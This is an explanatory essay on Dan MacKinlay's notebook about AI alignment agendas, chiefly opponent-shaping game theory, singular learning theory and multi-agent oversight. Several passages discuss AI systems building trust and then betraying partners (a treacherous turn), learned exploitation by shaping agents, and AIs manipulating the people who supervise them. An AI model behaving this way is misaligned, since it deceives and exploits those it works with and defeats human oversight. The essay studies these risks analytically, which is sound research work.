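# Dan MacKinlay's notes on AI alignment proposals and research agendas

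## Who Dan MacKinlay is and how his notebook works

Dan MacKinlay is a machine-learning researcher in Melbourne who publishes a large research notebook online. Part of it deals with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. People who work on alignment disagree about what makes it hard, so the field has split into research agendas, each with its own account of the problem and how to make progress on it. MacKinlay's notes collect many of these agendas. He is also a managing editor of a new journal for alignment research.

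His professional work is mostly statistics and machine learning for the physical sciences. *Welcome to Dan's brain*, the front page of the notebook, has entries on groundwater, flood forecasting, climate simulation and his own method, Gaussian ensemble belief propagation, which corrects million-pixel fluid simulations as new measurements arrive. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the method for 2025. His profile on LessWrong, *dan mackinlay*, lists AI for science, safety for AI, human ecology and Indonesian death metal remixes. LessWrong is an online forum that hosts much of the alignment discussion.

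The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, lists MacKinlay under CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, though he may have left since. In a notebook entry that was online by December 2025, he says he has turned down a post he had pursued for a decade, and offers to consult on AI safety from February 2026. He has also published his failed application to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, for money to change careers. In it he proposed two routes into the field: a programme on "bias-robust oversight" at the University of Technology Sydney, and work with Daniel Murfet of the research organisation Timaeus on measuring the complexity of trained neural networks.

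In *Dan Mackinlay*, his statement for the Future of Life Institute, MacKinlay explains why he cares about existential safety (preventing disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). One reason is that he wants to go on existing himself. The other comes from evolutionary history, in which organisms with more powerful minds have been able to remake the ecosystems they entered. A new kind of intelligence would now enter the most interconnected world there has ever been, so he expects greater disruption than ever before. Without care, he thinks, people could die out as mammoths, giant marsupials and other megafauna did after humans reached their habitats.

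This is a reasonable argument for taking care, but it leaves open how large the risk is. AI companies choose how to train their systems and can test them before release, a kind of control that mammoths never had over the humans who hunted them. Alignment researchers disagree about whether that control is good enough, and an analogy with extinct animals cannot settle the question. MacKinlay seems aware of narrower questions. In a LessWrong comment, he recommends an essay in which George Hosu relies less on evolution and asks why countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race in the same way to build biological ones. Still, MacKinlay thinks in ecological terms throughout the notebook. In one entry he traces intelligence from single cells to planet-wide computation, and in another he connects what an agent wants with what helps it reproduce.

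### What kind of document the notebook is

MacKinlay publishes the kind of notebook that scientists usually keep private, a running record of readings, calculations and ideas that went nowhere. He does so because he thinks the contents of his head are no use if they stay there. He calls it a "higgledy heap of half-finished notebooks and occasional polished essays". It has about a million words and covers bicycles, headaches and the Sundanese language as well as AI alignment.

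A paper presents a fixed argument, usually after peer review, whereas a notebook page is not refereed and has no final version. It can be a list of links one month and an essay the next, and the author can change his mind in between without explaining why. A notebook is therefore useful for seeing what a researcher is reading, but it may not reflect his settled opinions.

MacKinlay deals with this partly by telling readers how far to trust his work. Writers on LessWrong often do this in an "epistemic status", a line or two at the top of a post. In the one for his 2025 post there on opponent shaping (learning that takes account of how one's own actions change what another learner will learn), he says he knows machine learning but not reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He describes the post as an attempt to educate himself, and asks readers to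 expect errors, find them and tell him. A researcher with a related paper helped him, and ChatGPT checked his mathematics. He left the worked example and the appendices in his notebook because he did not want to spend hours retyping the equations.

This frankness is useful, but readers still do not know where the errors are. The post covers work outside MacKinlay's specialty, and his invitation to correct it helps only if specialists send corrections.

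He rates his essay *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* higher, describing its argument as "a solid back-of-the-envelope analysis" of well-understood concepts that people often neglect. The essay, which appears both in the notebook and on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the advice that professionals should quit their jobs and apply to AI safety organisations. He thinks this advice misjudges the odds, especially for mid-career people, who have the most to lose by switching, and he built an interactive calculator so that they could enter their own numbers.

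The essay also shows how he revises in public. It began as a draft for a forum event that encourages people to post unfinished work, and he later edited its style. What is apparently an earlier version has a milder title, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*. Calling the advice "miscalibrated" criticizes the people who give it, and needs more evidence than calling the career move "failure prone", since a gamble can fail often and still be worth recommending. The apparently earlier version follows Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives away roughly a tenth of her income, and measures the good she does in donation-equivalent dollars. MacKinlay separates the harm a failed move does to her from the harm it does to the field, and remarks that a field devoted to alignment loses credibility if its own hiring runs on opaque and misaligned incentives.

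Readers can look for MacKinlay's views on alignment agendas in the notebook's front page, the LessWrong post on opponent shaping, the Future of Life Institute statement, his other forum essays and comments, the scripts he shares, and the announcements of the journal. Only the opponent-shaping post works through a technical alignment argument at length. The front page covers many more topics, but gives only a short summary of each note.

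### How he sorts the notes

Most notes in the notebook have a subtitle, a one-sentence summary and a string of tags, often ten or more. The tags include "AI safety", "incentive mechanisms", "statmech" and "faster pussycat". The notebook has no chapters, so a note on singular learning theory can sit under both physics and AI safety. This suits AI safety because it borrows from so many other subjects.

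The tags are a rough guide at best. The note on agent foundations lacks the "AI safety" tag, although agent foundations is one of the older alignment agendas. The omission is more likely an oversight than a judgment, because the note has exactly the same subtitle and tags as a different one, on collaboration between people and machines. MacKinlay seems to have copied the header of an existing file and never changed it.

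The summaries need similar caution. Nearly all begin with "Wherein", in a parody of old chapter headings. Two notes share the same summary, and a third ends with the remark that its subject "is described in measured, passive terms", which looks like a leftover from instructions to a language model. That is plausible, since MacKinlay has posted a 2024 script on GitHub that sends files in his site's format to ChatGPT for tidying. Such summaries probably give a fair idea of what a note covers, but they are weak evidence of what he thinks about it.

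Another of his scripts, last updated in February 2025, uses vector embeddings to link each post to similar ones. A language model running on his own machine turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get lists that are close together. The script stores these lists in a database, finds each post's nearest neighbours and writes their names into the header of the post's file so that the site's template can display them. A link means that two notes use related language, not that MacKinlay thinks one agenda supports the other. A note that attacks an idea may well be linked to one that defends it.

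A script from October 2025 is part of his editorial work. It turns a collection called "journal_of_alignment" in Zotero, a free reference manager, into a Word document that lists the references with their tags. Here too he sorts papers with tags, so one paper can belong to several topics.

### The agendas in the notebook

"Aligning AI systems" is MacKinlay's broadest note on the field. Its subtitle mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. In his summary, MacKinlay treats alignment as a property of a whole system that includes the body of human writing, the first round of training on it, RLHF, the eventual use of the model, and the surrounding institutions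 and economics. On that view, each of the agendas below works on part of the system.

**Interpretability** is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A neural network runs on billions of numbers set by training, not on rules written by hand, and good answers on a test don't show whether it would behave as well elsewhere. MacKinlay has several notes on the subject. One covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to take a network apart into units whose role a person can follow. It discusses sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Another note covers tracing an answer back to particular training examples. A third is about developmental interpretability, the search for abrupt changes in how a network works as it trains.

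That third note draws on singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. For such models the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, since many of them can change with no effect. The theory replaces it with the local learning coefficient, λ. In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters λ equals *d*/2, and in a neural network it can be far smaller. MacKinlay has a separate note on estimating it. The procedure starts from a trained network, lets its parameters wander at random while a pull keeps them near the starting point, and records how much the error rises on average. With *n* training examples, the estimate is

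λ ≈ (*n* / log *n*) × (average error while wandering − error at the start)

A small rise means that many nearby settings work about equally well, so the network is simpler than it looks. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) argues that safety researchers should care about the theory. He compares today's AI with early steam engines, which people built and ran before they had the science to prevent disasters. He says the theory could relate the data that goes into a model to the structures that form inside it, which would help researchers interpret finished models and align them.

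**Value learning** means inferring what people want from their behaviour or judgments, so that an AI can act on it. People use this approach because it is hard to write down a goal that covers every case. RLHF is its most widely used form, and MacKinlay's note on fine-tuning outlines the steps. People choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The main model is then trained to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. The penalty makes it harder for the main model to find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

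**Scalable oversight** covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. Wolfe, in *RLAIF*, a guide to training with feedback from AI, notes that Meta's Llama 2 needed more than a million human preference judgments, and describes research in which language models supply such judgments instead. This saves labour but doesn't necessarily help with difficult work, because an AI judge may share the blind spots of the system it is judging. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. In the notebook, MacKinlay raises oversight mainly in notes on other topics, such as the one on AI persuasion, where he is concerned with systems that can win over their human auditors.

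**Agent foundations** is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Its premise is that nobody can reliably give a powerful agent a safe goal without first knowing what "agent" and "goal" mean. Researchers in the field often study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simpler ones and picks the actions with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI, but it helps researchers ask precise questions about ideal agents. MacKinlay has a note on AIXI. The summary of his agent foundations note is about QACI, a proposal to define an AI's goal mathematically through the answer a person would have given if someone had asked them a different question. He also has a note on infrabayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can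 represent.

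## The approach he favours: game theory for agents that learn

MacKinlay argues at length for only one agenda in his notes, game theory, which is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, he says he wants to know how people could encourage powerful models to "co-evolve" with them. He likes game-theoretic models because they depend little on how an AI works inside and because they include action, and he thinks researchers haven't explored them enough. He sees them as a complement to technical work such as singular learning theory. His LessWrong post *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* (2025) develops the idea for agents that learn from each other.

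This approach has much in its favour. AI systems change quickly, and a discovery about the insides of one network may not hold for its successor. A game specifies only what each party can do and what each gets as a result, so the same analysis can cover a hand-written program, a neural network or a government. It also covers problems that researchers would miss by studying one model at a time. For example, two trading systems might each work as their owners intended and still learn to ruin each other. The approach may not be under-explored, since machine-learning researchers have worked on it for years, but MacKinlay complains that few people have used their results to think about the strategic risks of AI.

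### Why repetition matters

MacKinlay claims that people and AIs can find "arbitrarily good" equilibria if they play repeated games, whereas a dominant agent in a one-shot game has no reason to cooperate. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what he means. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet once end up with 1 each.

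Now suppose they play again and again, and each threatens to defect forever after the other's first defection. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 a round. A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. The comparison depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

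which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Players who care at least half as much about the next round as about this one can therefore keep cooperating out of self-interest.

MacKinlay is right about the basic contrast, but "arbitrarily good" goes too far, because no equilibrium of this game gives both players more than 3 a round. The argument also works only if each player can hurt the other. Suppose one player is so strong that endless conflict would still bring it 2.5 a round instead of 1. The threshold rises to 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If conflict brings it 3 or more, the threat of conflict can't make it cooperate, however patient it is. People could be similarly unable to deter a much more powerful AI, even if the game never ends.

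The game may also end. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that if both players know how many rounds there will be, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. An AI that expected to stop needing people one day would expect something like a last round.

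Even a repeated game with no last round can have bad equilibria as well as good ones. If both players always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, note that most games of reasonable complexity have infinitely many equilibria, some of them terrible. The repeated-game argument therefore shows only that cooperation is possible. Whether agents reach it depends on how they learn, so the approach depends more on how an AI is built than MacKinlay suggests.

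### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of reinforcement learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player lost 1 point a round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 3. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.96, above the threshold for cooperation, which is again 0.5. Even so, the learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the score for mutual defection.

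The reason lies in how they learn. Each agent's policy is a set of probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After a batch of games, the agent shifts these probabilities in whatever direction would have raised its own total reward, treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. At first both policies are random, so the other player's next move depends little on what the agent has just done. Defecting brings an immediate gain and hardly any punishment, so both agents defect more often. Cooperating then brings even less reward, because it usually meets a defection, and before long both agents defect all the time. Neither agent accounts for how its own defections teach the other to defect.

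### LOLA and Advantage Alignment

Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) to put that fact into the calculation. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one ordinary learning step, and adjusts its own policy to do well after that step. It changes its policy in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the expected long-term rewards of the agent and its opponent, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to the agent's and the opponent's parameters, and η is the size of the opponent's step. The term ∇₁V₁ is ordinary learning. The rest is a second-order correction, meaning that it contains a slope of a slope. ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the opponent's learning, and ∇₂V₁ measures what the agent would gain from the redirection. LOLA agents playing each other averaged −1.06 a round, close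 to full cooperation. Most learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

MacKinlay's post gives a different correction, (∇₁∇₂V₁)∇₂V₂. This measures how the agent's policy affects what it gains from a step the opponent will take anyway, so it leaves out the shaping. Foerster and colleagues deliberately dropped this term. MacKinlay's verbal explanation fits the correct formula, and he probably took the wrong one from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which uses it in its proof that LOLA is a form of the paper's own method. The proof can probably be repaired, because the two corrections differ only in that V₁ and V₂ are swapped.

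He is right that LOLA is awkward to use. Second derivatives take a lot of computation for a large network, and estimates of them are noisy. He also objects that the agent must see all its opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues had partly dealt with this by having the agent estimate the parameters from the opponent's moves. In a game where agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour, they did so about 60% of the time with estimated parameters and about 80% with the real ones.

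Advantage Alignment avoids second-order slopes altogether. Duque and colleagues assume that each agent tries to maximise its reward and picks an action more often the more reward it expects from it. They then work with advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average value of the situation in which the agent takes it. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with an effective advantage:

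A\* = A₁ + βγ × (Σ γ^(t−k) A₁ₖ) × A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and the opponent's advantages in the current round, t. The sum runs over the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, k < t, and the discount factor γ makes older rounds count for less. β sets the weight of the added term. Duque and colleagues also have a version for more than two players, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) restates with one such product for each opponent.

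For example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that had an advantage of +2 in the one earlier round might consider an action that is bad for itself (−1) and good for its opponent (+1). The sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the added term is 0.9 × 1.8 × 1 = 1.62, and the effective advantage is −1 + 1.62 = 0.62. An ordinary learner would make this action less likely, but the Advantage Alignment agent makes it more likely. If the earlier advantage had been −2, the effective advantage would be −1 − 1.62 = −2.62, and the agent would reduce the action's probability more than an ordinary learner would.

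The agent thus learns to help its opponent after things have gone well and to hurt it after they have gone badly. This is much easier to reason about than LOLA, as MacKinlay says. The agent no longer needs the opponent's parameters but, as he points out, it does need to know the opponent's rewards, from which it learns to estimate A₂. That condition is hard to meet outside a laboratory, since companies and states often have good reasons to hide what they want.

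### What happens when shapers meet other agents

Duque and colleagues tested the method in several games. In their version of the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a three-by-three grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 3. Both therefore do best by leaving each other's coins alone. The researchers matched Advantage Alignment against six other kinds of agent, including ones that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Each pairing set ten trained copies of one kind against ten of the other, for 50 episodes of 16 turns. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with the agents that always cooperated, and those that always defected could not exploit them.

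Commons Harvest Open is a larger game in which seven agents share six apple bushes. Eating an apple earns 1, but apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy agents can destroy a bush permanently. Five copies of the Advantage Alignment agent shared the bushes with two exploiters and scored 1.63 on average, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0. No other method averaged more than 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten trained agents, so a typical one would probably have done worse.

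The shaping agents were the majority in this experiment, but MacKinlay reverses the numbers and describes two of them getting five others to conserve the apples. The actual result is less impressive as a case of a few agents reforming many.

He also reads too much into the Coin Game results. He calls opponent-shapers "catalysts" and argues that even a selfish agent should want to play against one, because the shaper will lead both to a good outcome. But Duque and colleagues had finished training the agents before these matches, so there was no learning to shape. The matches show that the method produces agents that reciprocate sensibly. Testing the catalyst claim would require an opponent that is still learning.

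Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) ran such tests in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, using a method called M-FOS. An M-FOS agent plays a long series of games against an opponent that learns between them, and searches for the behaviour that brings it the most reward over the whole series. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They used two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, each of which replied with a single token for its move. The first copy updated after every 20-round episode. The second, the shaper, also saw running totals of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its own play changed the first copy.

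The table gives average scores from these experiments and from LOLA's. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the games use different payoffs.

| Experiment | Ordinary learner facing another | Ordinary learner facing a shaper | The shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA (Foerster and colleagues) | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS (Lu and colleagues) | −1.98 | −2.14 | −0.51 |
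| Coin Game, M-FOS (Lu and colleagues) | 4.25 | −24.62 | 44.26 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, language models (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |
| Stag Hunt, language models (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

LOLA helped its partner, as MacKinlay would expect. M-FOS left its partner worse off than another ordinary learner would have, and so did the language-model shaper in the prisoner's dilemma. In Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together and neither gains by betraying the other, the shaper solved the coordination problem for both players. A selfish shaper helps its partner when their interests match, but can do serious harm when they don't.

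These experiments support MacKinlay's view that game theory carries over between kinds of AI. Two ordinary language models fell into mutual defection, like far simpler learners before them. But the models were tiny by current standards and could not talk, and real agents might use language to make promises or threats. The opponent also had to keep training on its own games, so a deployed model with fixed parameters can be influenced this way only to the extent that it adapts within a conversation.

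MacKinlay discusses a study by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) that tried to steer people as they learn. Training an AI by reinforcement learning takes far more practice than any volunteer would sit through, so the researchers recorded people choosing between buttons, trained a neural network to imitate how they learned, and trained an AI to steer this simulated person. The AI's strategies then worked on real people. An AI rewarded for its own winnings built up trust and then betrayed it, while one rewarded for fairness led players to equal outcomes. Sometimes the AI gave up a reward, and MacKinlay explains this as a way to hide the pattern from the person.

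He concludes that opponent-shaping agents should be at least as good at steering people, but this doesn't follow. Advantage Alignment relies on a simple formula for how opponents choose, and people may not fit it. Dezfouli and colleagues' simulated person learned its habits from human data, including any that the formula would miss.

### Manipulation, treacherous turns and deterrence

MacKinlay thinks opponent shaping can turn the vague fear of AI manipulation into something measurable. Researchers could vary how accurately an agent models its opponent, as well as β, which he reads as how much the agent cares about influencing that opponent. Varying accuracy makes sense, since the worry is about AIs that understand people better than people understand them. But β is a poor measure of manipulation. In Duque and colleagues' derivation, it describes how strongly the opponent's choices follow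 the opponent's own expected rewards, and raising it makes the agent return both favours and injuries more strongly. A better measure would compare what people get with and without the shaper, as the table does for ordinary learners.

The shaper's goal matters at least as much as its skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that M-FOS stopped exploiting its partners when the researchers rewarded it for the average score of all players. Developers can use game theory to predict what an AI with a given goal will do to others, but not to work out how to give the AI that goal.

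A **treacherous turn** occurs when an AI cooperates while it is weak or watched, then defects once defecting benefits it. MacKinlay suggests that a patient, selfish agent would build trust in order to exploit it later. He says the added term in Advantage Alignment captures this timing, but leaves the analysis to future work. In fact, the term makes betrayal less attractive the better the past has been. In the worked example with a good past, an action that leaves the opponent worse off by 1 lowers the effective advantage by 1.62, so training reinforces such a betrayal only if the agent gains more than 1.62 from it.

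M-FOS is a better model of what he has in mind. Against an ordinary learner, it played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then started exploiting it. The language-model shaper cooperated steadily for a while to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. Both agents learned this because training repeatedly rewarded them for betraying their partners. But in the treacherous turn that worries safety researchers, an AI defects after behaving well throughout training, so anyone modelling it would have to explain how the AI comes to expect a gain from defection that it has never had.

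MacKinlay is most hopeful about deterrence between AIs of equal ability. He predicts a "Mutually Assured Shaping" equilibrium, in which neither AI tries to dominate because trying would leave it worse off. His evidence is an experiment in which Foerster and colleagues gave one agent a more advanced version of LOLA that expects its opponent to use LOLA too. Two ordinary LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. When one used the advanced version, its score fell to −1.17 and its opponent's to −1.14.

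This is weak evidence for a claim about powerful AIs. The agents played one small game, remembered only the last round and learned only by following gradients. Foerster and colleagues warned that an opponent with a broader search might exploit LOLA, and five years later Lu and colleagues built one, called M-FOS. It scored −0.73 against LOLA, while LOLA scored −2.09, less than it would have got if both had always defected. That was when the researchers trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants and keeps the best. When they used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm instead, the two sides scored about the same. So two agents that look evenly matched may not be if one has found a better search method.

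The game of Chicken is closer to military deterrence. Two drivers head towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve, and if neither does, both lose 100. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. Although they were equally capable, each wrongly treated the other as an ordinary learner that would back down, so both drove straight on. Two M-FOS agents, which had trained against each other, averaged −0.01. These results fit another idea in MacKinlay's post, that catastrophic conflict is most likely when near-equals misjudge each other's strength. He offers it only as a hypothesis, but the experiments support it better than they support his hopes for stable deterrence.

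## His judgments on interpretability, scalable oversight, value learning and agent foundations

MacKinlay comments on the other agendas only in passing, so readers who want his opinion of them must infer part of it.

### Interpretability

MacKinlay seems to have published no general verdict on interpretability. Within the field, he has probably worked most on singular learning theory, which he regards as a complement to game theory, though he doesn't explain how the two fit together.

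The theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient λ. Near a trained network's parameters are other settings whose error is within a small amount ε of the network's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, which means that a great many settings are nearly as good as the one training found.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, w. If its error is w², the values of w with error within 0.0001 of the minimum run from −0.01 to 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If its error is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, and λ is 1/4. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Local Learning Coefficient* why researchers can't just count the directions in which the error is flat. The curve w⁴ is so flat at its minimum that in a standard count, w would appear to have no effect and λ would be 0.

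The coefficient matters because it affects which solution a learner settles on. As *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains, Sumio Watanabe showed that λ is the right measure of complexity to use in a standard formula for choosing between models. With n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × error + λ log n

Suppose one solution has an average error of 0.10 and a λ of 50, while a simpler one has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 445 and 248, so the learner selects the simpler solution. With 100,000, the totals are about 10,576 and 11,230, so the learner selects the more accurate one. It switches abruptly at around 31,000 examples, like the changes that developmental interpretability researchers look for during training.

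In AXRP's podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland hopes the theory will help people tell when a test of an AI predicts its behaviour after release, and "someday" help them detect that a model is planning a treacherous turn. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, an interview with Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, supports looking inside a model because it can change internally with no visible effect.

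This is a strong case, and it shows a weakness in game theory. An agent that reciprocates sincerely can make exactly the same moves as one that is waiting to betray its partner, until the betrayal. Game theory can help predict when betrayal would benefit an agent, and interpretability might reveal whether an AI is preparing for it. MacKinlay may have this in mind when he calls the two complementary.

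So far, though, researchers have mostly shown that they can measure λ. In the version published in 2025, Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, simplified networks for which mathematicians can calculate λ exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* covers examples with up to 100 million parameters, as well as image and language models. For ordinary networks there is usually no exact value to compare with.

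MacKinlay addresses this gap on a small scale with his own code, *lambda_hat*, which compares estimators on networks with up to about 100,000 parameters. At that size he can check the estimators against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an older sampling method that is dependable but too slow for large networks. He warns that estimating the coefficient "can be tricky".

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not answer Hoogland's question about treacherous turns, because λ is a single number that an honest network and a treacherous one could share. The theory also describes a Bayesian learner that weighs all settings at once, whereas AI companies train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through them. To use the theory against treachery, researchers would need a quantity that changes when a network starts planning to betray people, and nobody has shown that λ does.

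The notebook's front page also describes MacKinlay's more theoretical work on a "no-coincidence" conjecture for neural networks. Roughly, if a network has a property that would almost never arise by chance, such as producing only negative outputs, there should be a reason, and a short hint should let a checker confirm the property without trying every input. Something similar might one day let developers confirm that a network never does a particular harmful thing, which is hard to establish by testing. However, the properties that matter for safety are much harder to define than the sign of a number.

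### Scalable oversight

MacKinlay's judgment is clearest on oversight, where he argues that managing many AIs is largely a problem of designing institutions. Two agents can keep each other cooperative by returning favours and injuries, but he expects this to fail in large groups, which need laws, markets and social norms. He therefore wants people to think less exclusively about aligning individual agents, and more about the rules, communication standards and monitoring that a society of agents would need.

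In the conclusion of his post, he bases this argument on the amount of computation required. If each of N agents keeps a separate model of every other, the group needs N(N − 1) models, which is 90 for ten agents and 999,000 for a thousand. He says this quadratic growth "formally demonstrates" why reciprocity between pairs fails at scale.

Earlier in the same post, however, he explains how to avoid most of that computation. Agents that train together can share their models of each other, which reduces the computation for training to roughly N, and agents that have stopped learning don't need the models at all. He then says that institutions are necessary because of the amount of experience agents would need, not the computation. Even without sharing, the quadratic computation might be manageable, since each agent in a group of a thousand would keep only 999 models.

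His argument from experience is better. MacKinlay guesses that agents might need a few million interactions to learn to cooperate. In a group of a thousand, an agent that needed a million interactions with each partner would need about a billion in total. Agents could save time by telling each other who has cheated, but that would be a reputation system, which is an institution. This makes his conclusion plausible, but he offers no proof or experiment, so "formally demonstrates" is too strong.

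Two recent studies test whether groups of AI agents need institutions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100, and nobody else, would spend $1,445 on average. The researchers wanted to see how the agents would trade safety against money.

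Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models, and 5 or less with the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

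Each agent did its own part, and too few checked the whole. The problem was not betrayal, since the agents had a common goal. In the sepsis task, 84% of the average gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These factors explained much less of the gap in the news task. Letting agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

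A safety officer and a written standard are institutions, so this result supports MacKinlay's recommendation. It does not support his reason for it, because the nine agents were on the same side and had no need to deter each other or to learn how their partners learn.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to the situation he describes, because each agent in its teams served a different person. It compares these teams with a single agent that served everyone. The table gives Claude Opus 5's scores as a percentage of the best achievable outcome, when team members could message each other.

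| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A leader told to put valuable jobs first |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | Telling agents which changes mattered most (about 97%) |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Strict instructions on booking urgent patients (95.3%) |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants filled a shared food order or made a group booking, and one of the users had a special request. A single agent serving all the users honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. When the researchers reran the Opus 5 teams' failures, 46% succeeded without any change, and putting a leader in charge of checkout barely improved on that. But 73% succeeded when the software stopped agents from checking out before reading their messages. So groups may well need institutions,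 but appointing a leader can help one group and do little for another.

One result bears on MacKinlay's point about size. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents sharing the computing budget, the share that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, though, so size may not be the only cause. The agents in both studies were also trained models with fixed parameters. A proper test of MacKinlay's prediction would put growing numbers of opponent-shaping agents together, with and without an institution, and record when cooperation breaks down.

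Institutions that work for people may need changes to work for AIs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical agents saw a record of an earlier success. In all 24 trials, every agent then chose the same option. The paper attributes the average loss in such groups to copies of a model responding alike to the same information. People are more varied, so a public notice that spreads a human crowd across several options might send every AI to the same one.

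The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* supports MacKinlay's wider point by arguing that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. But institutions solve only part of the oversight problem. Researchers also want to supervise work that is too difficult for people to judge, and a law against dangerous drug designs achieves little if no inspector can recognise one. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues for tackling this directly, by using plentiful AI labour to study how AIs behave and developing tools to make their thinking more transparent. MacKinlay worries that AIs could learn to manipulate the people who check them, though he doesn't reject such work.

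### Value learning

The same worry applies to value learning. MacKinlay does not seem to have assessed the agenda as a whole, but he has written several times about what he calls "human reward hacking", in which an AI changes the preferences or judgments of the people it learns from. He treats the person as another learner whom the AI can shape, while simple methods of value learning assume that a person's preferences are fixed and there for the AI to discover.

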